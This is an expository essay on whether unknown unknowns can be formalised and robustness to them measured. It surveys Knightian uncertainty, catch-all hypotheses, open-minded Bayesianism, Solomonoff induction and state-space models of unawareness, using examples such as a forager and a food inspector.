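# Can unknown unknowns be formalised, and can robustness to the unanticipated be measured?

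## What unknown unknowns are, and why measuring robustness to them seems paradoxical

An unknown unknown is a possibility missing from the decision-maker's own description of the world. The phrase became famous in February 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, told a news briefing that besides "known unknowns", which we know we do not know, there are "unknown unknowns", which we do not know we do not know. Engineers were familiar with the distinction by the 1950s. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde find similar ideas in several fields in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. Economists write about unforeseen contingencies, philosophers about state space uncertainty, and organisation scholars about bolts from the blue. The paper's examples include industrial accidents, scientific discoveries and political uprisings that many people had not even considered as possibilities.

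Such possibilities are hard to reason about exactly. Probability theory assigns numbers to events, but nobody can assign a number to an event that nobody has thought of. Testing has a similar problem, since examiners can set only the conditions they think of. Yet some people, plans and organisms do cope with surprises better than others, and it would be useful to know in advance which ones will.

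### A forager and a mushroom

An example adapted from *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) introduces the basic terms. In the paper, an artificial agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. The example works equally well with a human forager.

Suppose she classifies caps as wide or narrow and as thick or thin, and assumes every mushroom is either edible or deadly. The eight possible combinations make up her state space, the set of all ways the world might be that her model distinguishes. An event is a set of states, so "this mushroom is deadly" is the set of the four states in which the mushroom is deadly. A probability distribution divides a total weight of 1 among the states, and the probability of an event is the sum of the weights of its states. A policy is a rule for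 what to do in each situation its holder may observe, such as "eat whatever looks like the mushrooms that have proved edible".

With these pieces, she can calculate whether to eat the mushroom. Let a meal be worth 1, death −1,000, and walking away 0, and let *p* be the probability that a mushroom with this cap is deadly. Eating is worth (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* on average, which is positive only if *p* is below 1 in 1,001. If long experience has shown that *p* is one in a million for wide, thick caps, she eats the mushroom.

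Now a deadly new variety with a wide, thick cap appears in the wood. Lehman and colleagues note that this might happen because the agent doesn't know every variety, moves to a slightly different ecosystem, or meets a variety that has only just evolved. By the forager's calculation, she should still eat the mushroom. The calculation contains no error, but her estimate came from the old varieties, and her state space has no variable for variety. Lehman and colleagues think it is rational to leave such a mushroom alone because it is new and might be deadly. A neighbour who follows the rule "eat only kinds that I have eaten before" would survive if she could tell the kinds apart, even though she didn't foresee the new variety either.

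The neighbour's policy is more robust in this case. Robustness is a policy's capacity to succeed, or to fail without catastrophe, when conditions differ from those assumed. Lehman and colleagues give another example, from aviation. An aeroplane that carries just enough fuel to reach its destination has a slight advantage on an ordinary day, but spare fuel would help it cope with many kinds of unexpected trouble without its operator having to know which kind is coming.

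Which of the two policies does better depends on which surprise comes, so caution does not guarantee robustness. If a blight kills every familiar variety, the cautious neighbour starves, while the forager, who goes by resemblance, may find plenty to eat. This dependence is much of why robustness is hard to measure, and it would remain hard to measure even if everyone agreed on what an unknown unknown was.

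Whether something is a known or an unknown unknown depends on the moment. When the forager bends down and sees that the mushroom is strange, she knows that she does not know what it is, so it has become a known unknown. Faulkner and colleagues define a known unknown as a gap in knowledge that a person is aware of at the relevant time, for instance while deciding what to do. The new variety was an unknown unknown when the forager settled on her policy, and it remains one if it looks so much like an old variety that she never notices the difference. Even if she does notice, that is not enough for her to know how to act. Lehman and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers that try to detect objects from categories absent from their training, since detecting such an object does not settle how to respond to it.

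### Three kinds of ignorance

The forager may be ignorant in three ways. She may have a probability for each outcome on her list but be unsure which will occur. She may have the list but be unable to put probabilities on it. Or the outcome may be missing from her list. Suppose the mushroom is harmless by itself but sickens anyone who drinks wine with it, and she has never conceived of a food that works like that. This third kind of ignorance is called unawareness, which means lacking the concept of an event rather than being unsure whether it will happen.

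The economist Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, came close to drawing all of these distinctions. He argued that a business doesn't need to foresee particular events if it knows all the alternative possibilities and can accurately ascertain the probability of each, because losses then average out over many ventures and become a fixed cost. Either condition can fail while the other at least partly holds, but the distinction for which Knight became known concerns probability. He used "risk" for measurable uncertainty, where calculation or past statistics give the distribution of outcomes in a group of cases. He reserved "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind, which generally arises because the situation is too nearly unique to belong to any such group. Knight mentions missing possibilities in only one sentence, in a list of the factors that make conduct uncertain. He writes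 that "for completeness" one should perhaps add occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year. Faulkner and colleagues explain that Keynes treated probability as a relation between a conclusion *a* and a body of evidence *h*, written *a*/*h* = α, where α is the degree of belief in *a* that the evidence justifies. He insisted that α generally has no definite numerical value, and that two such degrees may not even be comparable as greater, smaller or equal. His 1937 examples of matters on which we "simply do not know" included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the position of private wealth-holders in 1970. Faulkner and colleagues point out that in most of his examples the possible outcomes are all known. The price of copper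 will be some number, and the war will either come or not. Only the more open-ended cases, above all the one about wealth-holders more than three decades later, leave much room for outcomes that nobody had imagined. Keynes's theory starts from a conclusion *a* that somebody has already stated, so it does not cover conclusions nobody has stated.

Faulkner and colleagues illustrate a missing outcome with a roulette player who knows only the European wheel, with pockets numbered 0 to 36, and sits down at an American one, which also has a pocket marked 00. She assigns a probability of 1/37 to each of the 37 pockets she knows about, though the wheel has 38. Her probabilities add up to 1 and are internally consistent, but she has assigned none to 00.

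This player differs from one who knows both wheels and wrongly believes that she is at a European one. The second player has thought of 00 and ruled it out, so she has a false belief rather than a missing idea. Black swans, the popular emblem of the unforeseen since Nassim Taleb's 2007 book, illustrate the second player's mistake. Europeans had used the black swan as a figure of speech for the impossible since the Roman poet Juvenal, so they had the concept long before Dutch explorers found the bird in Australia. Faulkner and colleagues also allow for a deeper ignorance, in which a person does not realise that there is a question at all, whereas the roulette player knows that she is waiting for a number.

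One reply to the problem of the missing entry is to add a line reading "anything else". The war example already has this form, since "war" and "no war" together cover every possibility. Adding such a line to the forager's list would make it complete, but she still would not know what the other possibilities are, how bad they might be, or what to do about them. One of the main disputes in the subject is whether a line of this kind solves the problem or only names it.

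Writers use the vocabulary inconsistently, especially the term "Knightian uncertainty". In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) uses it for situations in which people can identify the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He reserves "ignorance" for cases where they cannot specify even the nature of the harm, and notes that some writers use "Knightian uncertainty" to cover both. Lehman and colleagues also use the term more broadly, placing it in the cell for unknown unknowns in their table of types of uncertainty.

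The difference matters in practice because a regulator who can list the possible outcomes can use methods that need no probabilities. Sunstein discusses two: the maximin rule, which says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and break-even analysis, by which a regulation that costs $100 million is worth having if its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Both methods depend on the list. If it omits the worst outcome, maximin compares the wrong outcomes, and if the true benefit can fall below the stated range, the break-even calculation doesn't show that the regulation is worth having. It therefore seems best to use "Knightian uncertainty" for any uncertainty to which no probability can be assigned, whether or not the outcomes can be listed, and to reserve "unknown unknown" for a possibility missing from the list.

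### The paradox of measurement

Suppose someone wants to compare the forager's policy with her neighbour's before either meets a surprise. Lehman and colleagues ask how one can "measure the robustness of a policy to what cannot be fully anticipated". The argument that this is difficult goes as follows.

1. To measure the robustness of a policy, one must score the policy under some set of test conditions.
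2. Whoever states the set has anticipated every condition in it.
3. The conditions that nobody anticipated are therefore outside the set.
4. So the score measures robustness to anticipated conditions, and misses the thing it was meant to measure.

A typical measure of robustness is *R*(π) = Σ *w*(*t*) *s*(π, *t*), where π is the policy, *t* runs over the test conditions, *s* is the policy's score in each condition and *w* is the condition's weight. The tester has to supply both the conditions and the weights. An unknown unknown is a condition that the tester has neither listed nor weighted.

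The gap can change which policy wins. Suppose the tester tries both policies in a wet season and a dry one, and the forager, who is less fussy, gathers ten meals in each season while her neighbour gathers eight. The forager wins this test. If the tester adds the deadly new variety to the conditions, the forager loses badly. If the tester adds the blight as well, the result depends on how much weight each disaster is given.

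Research on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy from rewards, gives a real example of the second step. According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly all methods for making such policies robust require the experimenter to quantify in advance how the rewards or the workings of the environment might change, or how noisy the program's observations might be. A new type of actor in the environment is a different kind of change, and adding noise to the old environment is a doubtful substitute for it. They also warn that training hard against the specified risks may increase the unspecified ones, because the program comes to rely on whatever the tests hold constant. Their example from outside computing is the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007, which they attribute at least in part to the assumption that defaults on high-risk loans could not become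 highly correlated, and to financial decisions optimised as though that assumption kept the risk under control.

Even so, the argument has several weak points. One is that its second step refers to anticipation without specifying whose. Someone in the next village may know well what the forager has never conceived, and could test the forager with it. Lehman and colleagues describe an unfamiliar task as an unknown unknown "from the perspective of the model", so the task's designer can know all about it. On this reading, testing a policy against surprises is not paradoxical, provided that the tester is not the policy's designer and doesn't tell the designer about the surprises in advance. But such a test draws on what somebody already knows, and the surprises that matter most may be those that no one has thought of.

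The first step can also be doubted, because it assumes that a measurement needs conditions stated beforehand. One could instead measure how much a policy stands to lose from a disturbance of a given size, whatever its cause, just as one can work out how long an aeroplane's spare fuel would keep it in the air without listing the reasons for a delay. Or one could wait and see how the policy copes with whatever conditions arise, much as natural selection works in Lehman and colleagues' account of evolution. Both approaches still involve assumptions. Measuring size requires a scale, and somebody has to decide which quantities to include in it, while waiting shows only how the policy handles the surprises that happen to occur.

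Finally, one can accept every step of the argument and still deny that it makes measurement pointless. Lehman and colleagues ask about what nobody can "fully" anticipate, and they hope to capture "at least some of it". A partial measure is worth having if policies that do well on the surprises in the test also tend to do well on the surprises left out. Whether they do is an empirical question that reasoning about the word "anticipated" cannot settle. As the blight and the deadly variety illustrate, the tendency could fail, or policies that do better on the tested surprises could even do worse on the others.

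The subject divides into three questions, and an answer to one need not carry over to the others. The first is whether mathematics can represent a possibility that its user has not conceived. Lehman and colleagues suspect that the answer may be no. The second is whether such possibilities can have probabilities. They might, even if nobody can describe them, since a naturalist may have grounds for estimating the chance that the next specimen will belong to a new species without any idea of what it will look like. Keynes's European war is the reverse case, because anyone can describe it but he thought no one could give it a probability. The third question is whether one can score a policy against what nobody foresaw. An airline that loads spare fuel has acted on a rough answer to this question without first answering the other two.

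## The view that ordinary probability already covers the unforeseen

On one influential view, the first two of these questions need no new mathematics, because people who have never thought of an event still behave as though they had odds on it. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, credit the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti with showing, in works published in 1931 and 1937, that an observer can derive a person's probabilities from the bets she is willing to make. With the values used earlier, the forager should eat a mushroom only if she puts the chance that it is deadly below 1 in 1,001. Anyone who sees her eat it can infer that she puts the chance below that figure, even if she has never heard of probability.

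In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended this reasoning from bets to choices in general. His theory represents an act as a function *f* that assigns a consequence *f*(ω) to each state ω in the state space Ω. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms of consistency, there is a probability μ and a utility *U* such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

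*V*(*f*) = Σ μ(ω) *U*(*f*(ω))

She doesn't need statistics to have such a μ, because it comes from her preferences. Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty then seems to disappear. The economist Milton Friedman accepted this and held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

The argument seems to extend to events nobody has foreseen. Suppose spare fuel costs an airline $500 a flight, and running short without it would cost $5 million. If the airline loads the fuel, it behaves as though the chance of needing it is at least 1 in 10,000. That chance covers every cause of delay, including those nobody at the airline has imagined. The airline can't avoid the choice by declining to name a probability, since the aeroplane has to leave either with the fuel or without it.

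But the fuel order reveals only one number for all the causes together, and Savage's theory cannot supply a number for any particular unimagined cause. Svetlova and van Elst point out that his decision-maker doesn't know which state will occur but has a complete list of the states, whereas a surprising event, by definition, cannot be on the list when she chooses. Since an act assigns an outcome to each state on the list, preferences among acts carry no information about states missing from it. An observer who knows about the deadly new variety may calculate that the forager put its chance below 1 in 1,001, but she had no opinion about new varieties, and the observer's number would not have helped her decide. Friedman's word "conceivable" does not distinguish what somebody could conceive from what this person has conceived.

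A related argument aims to show that people ought to have consistent odds. If a person's odds break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell her a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which she loses whatever happens. Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, replies that such arguments fail when unforeseen events are possible. A rational person may refuse to bet either on an event or on its opposite, because she worries about how the bet would affect her if something unforeseen happened. The Dutch book guarantees a loss only across the outcomes on the bookmaker's list. People's actual choices also do not always fit a single probability. Daniel Ellsberg found in 1961 that many people prefer gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown ones, which led some theorists to replace the single probability with a set of them.

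### The catch-all hypothesis

A defender of ordinary probability can answer by adding "anything else" to the list. The formal version of that line is the catch-all hypothesis *C*, which is true if none of the stated hypotheses is. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, trace the idea to the philosopher Abner Shimony's work of 1970 and note that Savage himself had voiced it earlier, in a discussion published in 1962. If *H*₁, …, *H*ₙ are the stated hypotheses, the probability of a piece of evidence *E* becomes

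*P*(*E*) = Σ *P*(*E*|*H*ᵢ) *P*(*H*ᵢ) + *P*(*E*|*C*) *P*(*C*)

With the catch-all *C* included, the probabilities of the hypotheses add up to 1 without anyone having to claim that the truth is among those stated. But according to Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Shimony proposed giving numerical probabilities only to the stated hypotheses, and not to *C*. They agree, and add that nobody can say what probability *C* gives to the evidence *E* either. A stated hypothesis gives the evidence a probability because it comes with a theory. *C* consists of all the theories nobody has stated, so *P*(*E*|*C*) would have to be an average over those theories, weighted by how probable each is, and nobody knows the theories or the weights.

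Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate the problem with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant kitchen for salmonella. She believes that 1% of dishes are infected in a kitchen that takes proper precautions and 20% in one that doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is careful, and 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, if it is careless. If she considers only these two hypotheses and initially thinks them equally probable, she becomes almost certain that the kitchen is careless.

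Suppose she had instead set aside 1% for the catch-all and divided the rest equally. The catch-all includes contamination that makes every test strip read positive, which would give the evidence a probability of 1, and faults that make every strip read negative, which would give it a probability of 0. *P*(*E*|*C*) is an average over such possibilities, so it could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on how they are weighted. With only 1% set aside, the probability that the kitchen is careless could therefore be anything from about 1.6% to nearly 100%.

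The inspector can still compare the stated hypotheses. When she divides the posterior probability of the careless kitchen by that of the careful one, the unknown *P*(*E*) cancels. She can therefore say that carelessness is 3.2 million times as probable as care, but not how probable either is.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn turn this partial result into a system they call open-minded Bayesianism. Their "vocal" version writes the catch-all's prior probability as an unspecified number τ between 0 and 1, multiplies the priors of the stated hypotheses by 1 − τ, and carries the unknowns through every calculation. Their "silent" version leaves the catch-all out of the calculations and makes every probability conditional on the truth being among the stated hypotheses. They recommend using the silent version until somebody proposes a new hypothesis, then switching to the vocal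 version just long enough to add it.

In the kitchen, the five positive results lead the inspector to think of a new hypothesis, that the strips are contaminated. She gives it some of the catch-all's probability, as if she had done so from the start, and keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. Economists call a rule of the same form reverse Bayesianism. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, contamination ends up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Standard Bayesian updating can't reach this result, because a hypothesis outside the original set has zero probability and no evidence can raise it.

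The philosopher John Earman worried that later theories would have to draw on an ever smaller reserve of probability, until a new one started with too little to compete. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that a reserve with no definite size cannot run low. Sterkenburg and de Heide doubt that this reply is clear. If the reserve's size, τ, is a definite but unknown number, it limits what a new hypothesis can receive, and Earman's worry still applies. If τ isn't definite, there is no fact about whether it is larger or smaller than any given number, and it is unclear what taking a share of it means.

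Sterkenburg and de Heide also find a more serious fault. A standard Bayesian whose initial set of hypotheses includes the true one will, with probability 1, converge on it as evidence accumulates. Open-minded Bayesians can fail to converge even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis, because people may keep proposing false hypotheses tailored to the existing data, and each of these gets credit for fitting that data. Sterkenburg and de Heide propose treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent did. This restores a guarantee of convergence but gives up the result that made the system attractive, since the five positive tests would no longer count in favour of contaminated strips and the inspector would have to test more dishes.

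The system has a further limit that matters more for unknown unknowns, which is that its space of possible evidence is fixed. Wenmackers and Romeijn define the catch-all as the set of all unstated probability functions over that space. They acknowledge that they haven't considered changes to the space, which they regard as generally more radical than changes of theory. Their catch-all can therefore include an unimagined explanation of positive and negative test results, but not an unimagined kind of result. The roulette player who knows only 37 pockets could give nearly all her probability to such a catch-all and still assign none to 00.

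### Estimating a risk when the argument may be flawed

In one kind of case, even a very rough guess about the catch-all is useful. Suppose a report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe *X* is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the report really gives the probability of *X* on the condition that its argument is sound. If *A* means that the argument is sound and ¬*A* that it is not, then

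*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|¬*A*) *P*(¬*A*)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. Even if this guess about *P*(*X*|¬*A*) is much too high, the second term is still the larger one with these numbers as long as *P*(*X*|¬*A*) exceeds about one in a million. Anyone who wants to rely on the report's figure therefore needs a reason to think that *P*(*X*|¬*A*) is lower than that.

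A one in a thousand chance that an argument is flawed is probably not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals' papers do. The rate of flaws would be higher still, because many flawed papers never need retracting. Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its calculations, its model or its background theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its background theory. He calculated how long the planet would take to cool, but radioactivity, which heats it from within, was still unknown. His error is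 the clearest case here of an unknown unknown because the concept needed to correct it did not yet exist.

Their main test case is particle physics. An influential safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the argument was meant to bound. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so the error had not concealed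 a danger. The example supports a high value for *P*(¬*A*) but does little to support a high value for *P*(*X*|¬*A*).

Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what *P*(*X*|¬*A*) is. Like *P*(*E*|*C*), it is an average over possibilities that nobody has listed. Their formula is still informative because the report's own figure is so close to zero that almost any value of *P*(*X*|¬*A*) would raise the estimate. If the report's figure were 10%, the same correction would hardly matter, and if it were close to 100%, the correction would lower the estimate.

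Critics might object that the argument proves too much, since nobody can demonstrate that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. This is reasonable for pencils, but the formula doesn't provide the judgment it relies on about how the unlisted possibilities divide between the two actions. A new collider is different because it creates conditions that are rare or absent on Earth, and people disagree about how much that should count.

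The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to find a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. The catastrophe can then go unforeseen only if both arguments are flawed. The physicists who assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could produce dangerous black holes used three lines of argument, each of which mattered only if the ones before it failed. But independence is hard to check. If Kelvin had made a second estimate from the cooling of the Earth using a different calculation, radioactivity would have made both wrong.

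### Valuing unforeseen events by resemblance

To choose between actions, one needs both a probability for the catch-all and an estimate of how good each action would be if something unforeseen happened. Bordley observes that analysts usually assume, without saying so, that every action would then be equally good, which lets them ignore the unforeseen. He rejects this assumption because an unforeseen event may closely resemble a foreseen one, in which case an action that works well for one will probably work well for the other.

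Bordley instead describes each event by a list of characteristics, ranked by how much they affect the value of the available actions. When an unforeseen event occurs, the decision-maker looks for foreseen events that match it on every characteristic. If there are none, the decision-maker drops the least important characteristic and looks again, repeating this until there is a match. An action's value in the unforeseen event is then its average value across the matching foreseen events. If nothing matches even on the most important characteristic, Bordley returns to the old assumption that all actions are equally good.

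Suppose an airline puts the chance of fog at the destination at 3% and of a closed runway at 1%. It allows another 1% for unforeseen events that resemble both equally because they also prevent landing on arrival. Bordley's method splits this last 1% equally between the two foreseen events, so the airline plans as if fog had a 3.5% chance and a closed runway 1.5%. In general, the weight of a foreseen event *E* is the sum of *m*(*A*)/|*A*| over all groups *A* of foreseen events that contain *E*, where |*A*| is the number of foreseen events in the group and *m*(*A*) is the total probability of the events, foreseen or not, that the method assigns to it. The decision-maker accounts for unforeseen events by raising the probabilities of foreseen ones, without having to describe the unforeseen events.

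This goes further than a bare catch-all because it assigns consequences to the reserve. It assumes that the characteristics that determine value are already listed and ranked correctly, that a simple average is the best estimate, and that the decision-maker can say how probable it is that something unforeseen will resemble each group. Bordley calls the idea a rule of thumb with obvious counterexamples. One is the deadly new mushroom, which matches the edible varieties in width and thickness, so the rule gives eating it the value of a good meal. Estimating by resemblance works when an unforeseen cause of delay has familiar effects, but it fails when the surprise lies in a characteristic that nobody thought to record.

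### A prior over every computable hypothesis

A more ambitious proposal would make the catch-all unnecessary by giving some probability to every hypothesis in advance. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made this proposal in 1964. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, presents it for the problem of predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s one digit at a time, a form into which one can code many other problems. A hypothesis μ gives a probability to every finite sequence, and it is computable if a program can calculate those probabilities. Since there are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, one can in principle arrange the computable hypotheses in a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … and give each a positive weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. The universal prior for a sequence *x* is the mixture

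ξ(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ μᵢ(*x*)

If any computable hypothesis is true, the predictions of this mixture converge, with probability 1, on the true probabilities. The mixture also performs nearly as well as each of its predictors, whatever the source of the data. If a predictor incurs a penalty of −log *p* each time it gives probability *p* to the digit that appears, the mixture's total penalty exceeds the *i*-th predictor's by at most −log *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is that predictor's weight. With base-2 logarithms, a predictor with a weight of 1 in 1,000 can lead the mixture by at most about 10 points, however long the sequence runs.

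This prior seems to supply what the catch-all lacked, because it already includes hypotheses that no one has thought of, and each gives definite probabilities to the evidence. But nobody can calculate it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had published the essential argument in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam required a universal method of prediction to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method can meet both conditions.

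1. Suppose some predictor meets both conditions.
2. Run it before any digits have appeared, and find a digit to which it gives a probability of at most ½. There must be one, since the two probabilities add up to 1. Make that the first digit of a sequence.
3. Run the predictor on the sequence so far, again find a digit to which it gives at most ½, and add that digit. Repeat without end.
4. Because the predictor is computable, these instructions are themselves a program, so the sequence is a computable pattern.
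5. But the predictor never gives the next digit a probability above ½, so it never learns the pattern. This contradicts the first condition.

Laplace's rule of succession, a simple predictor, shows how the construction works. It estimates the chance of a 0 as (*z* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *z* is the number of 0s among the *n* digits so far. Suppose the construction chooses 0 whenever the two digits are equally likely. The estimate starts at ½, so the first digit is 0. The chance of another 0 is then ⅔, so the construction chooses the less likely digit, 1. The chances are now equal again, and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule never gives the next digit a chance above ½. One could add a hypothesis of alternation to the predictor, but the same construction would then produce a different sequence that the improved predictor fails to predict.

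Solomonoff knew that his mixture was not computable, and the mathematician Leonid Levin later made a modified version rigorous. Levin's version relaxes the requirement of computability: a program must approach each probability from below, but need not determine how close it has come. The enlarged class contains a universal mixture. Sterkenburg shows that the problem remains, because predicting the next digit means dividing one of these probabilities by another, and the resulting predictions do not meet even the relaxed requirement. If the requirement is relaxed further, a version of the same argument applies at the next level. He concludes that there is no universal method of prediction.

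Using an approximation does not help much either. Somebody has to decide when to stop calculating, and if a program decides, the result is an ordinary computable predictor with a blind spot. The predictions also depend on the choice of programming language, because Solomonoff's approach favours hypotheses with short programs, and which programs are short varies with the language. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that the predictions are subjective without a principled choice of language, and that no computable approximation has the long-run behaviour that was supposed to make the choice unimportant.

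Putnam's argument shows that every predictor anyone can actually run leaves out some computable possibility. It does not identify a pattern that nobody can learn, since for every sequence it constructs, some other program predicts that sequence perfectly from the beginning. An opponent who knew the predictor could produce such a sequence deliberately, but the argument gives no reason to think one is likely otherwise. Even an uncomputable predictor would work only on the digits it received. If the forager's digits record only the width and thickness of caps and whether each mushroom proved deadly, no prior over them will distinguish a new variety from an old one of the same shape.

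### What a reserve of probability can decide

In practice, ordinary probability assigns a probability to unforeseen events as a group, with little or no description of what they might be. That is enough for some decisions. For example, an airline deciding how much spare fuel to carry needs only the probability of a delay that the fuel would cover, whatever the cause.

The choice between the forager's policy and her neighbour's is harder. As before, the forager gets ten meals a season, her neighbour gets eight, and death counts as −1,000. If both women set aside 1% for "something we haven't thought of", the better policy depends on how that 1% divides between the deadly new variety and the blight. If it all belongs to the new variety, the neighbour's policy is better by about 8 meals a season on average. If it all belongs to the blight, the forager's is better by about 12. The two policies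 are equally good when roughly 60% of the reserve belongs to the new variety. The women can therefore agree on the size of the reserve and still have no way to choose. To divide it, they would have to think of the new variety and the blight, which would then no longer be unknown unknowns.

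## The view that the unforeseen can be modelled as missing concepts

A reserve of probability shows how much room a person leaves for surprises, but not which concepts she lacks. Since the late 1980s, computer scientists, economists and philosophers have tried to model which concepts are missing. The state spaces that economists already used to describe knowledge are an obvious starting point, but a short proof shows why they are surprisingly difficult to use for this purpose.

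### Why a single state space leaves no room for unawareness

The usual model of knowledge has a set *S* of states and, for each event *E*, a set *K*(*E*) of the states in which a person knows that *E* has happened. She knows *E* when every state she considers possible belongs to *E*. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example based on Sherlock Holmes. Suppose the dog barks if a man breaks into the house, and the cat howls if a strange dog gets in. On a quiet night, Holmes concludes that there was no intruder. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible: a man, a dog, or no intruder.

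On the quiet night Watson doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he hasn't ruled out the state in which the dog barks and he does know. Several economists had taken this double ignorance as a sign of unawareness. But the quiet night is the only state in which Watson is unaware of the break-in by this test, and he is aware of the quiet night. In the model he is therefore aware of being unaware of one particular possibility, which is absurd.

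Dekel and colleagues then asked whether any other definition of unawareness could do better. They let *U*(*E*) be the set of states in which a person is unaware of *E*, under any definition of unawareness, and imposed three conditions. Here ¬*E* is the set of states outside *E*.

- **Plausibility:** *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*E*)). A person who is unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that she does not know it.
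- **KU introspection:** *K*(*U*(*E*)) = ∅. She never knows that she is unaware of *E* in particular, although she may know that she is unaware of something.
- **AU introspection:** *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)). If she is unaware of *E*, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They added a standard assumption about knowledge called necessitation, *K*(*S*) = *S*, which means that a person always knows whatever is true in every state, for example that a mushroom is either deadly or not. Now let *E* be the event that a mushroom reacts badly with wine, and suppose the forager is unaware of it.

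1. By AU introspection, she is unaware of her own unawareness, so *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)).
2. By plausibility, applied to the event *U*(*E*), she doesn't know that she doesn't know about it, so *U*(*U*(*E*)) ⊆ ¬*K*(¬*K*(*U*(*E*))).
3. By KU introspection, *K*(*U*(*E*)) is empty. Its complement is the whole space *S*, so the set on the right of step 2 is ¬*K*(*S*).
4. By necessitation, *K*(*S*) is the whole space, so ¬*K*(*S*) is empty.
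5. *U*(*E*) is therefore empty too, and there is no state in which she is unaware of *E*.

The same argument works for any event, so nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything. Giving up necessitation doesn't help much by itself. Dekel and colleagues show that if a person who knows one event also knows whatever follows from it, then anyone unaware of even one thing knows nothing. They also consider a very mild assumption, that someone who is aware of a claim knows trivial truths about it, such as "if the mushroom is deadly, it is deadly". This assumption implies that anyone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

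They attribute the problem to two features of the standard model. The first, which they call "real states", is that every statement is either true or false in every state. The second, "event sufficiency", is that whether a person knows a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true. The model uses a single set of states as both the analyst's description of the world and the person's own, although an unaware person's description should be less complete.

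### Ways round the theorem

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already given up event sufficiency in 1988. Schipper (2014) explains in *Unawareness* that they attach to each state a list of the sentences a person is aware of. She explicitly knows a sentence only if it is true in every state she considers possible and is on her list. "The mushroom is deadly or it isn't" and "the mushroom reacts with wine or it doesn't" are true in exactly the same states, but the forager's list can include one without the other.

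Schipper finds this model awkward to interpret because it gives people "implicit" knowledge of things they have never thought of. He compares this to Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is not aware of it.

Others defend the single state space. In *On the state-space model of unawareness*, Rathke (2023) argues that an unaware person violates necessitation anyway, so nobody can use that assumption to refute the model. He replaces necessitation with a revised version. If he keeps the three conditions on unawareness, his version can't imply even the mild assumption about trivial truths, because that assumption is enough to bring the problem back.

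In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2015) question whether the three conditions need to hold in every state. Some states represent situations that an analyst wants to predict, while others appear only to describe what somebody believes. For instance, to model rational people who doubt each other's rationality, an analyst needs states in which they are irrational, without predicting that any of them will be. Fritz and Lederman require the three conditions only in the situations to be predicted, and construct a three-state model in which a person is unaware of something and the conditions hold in those situations.

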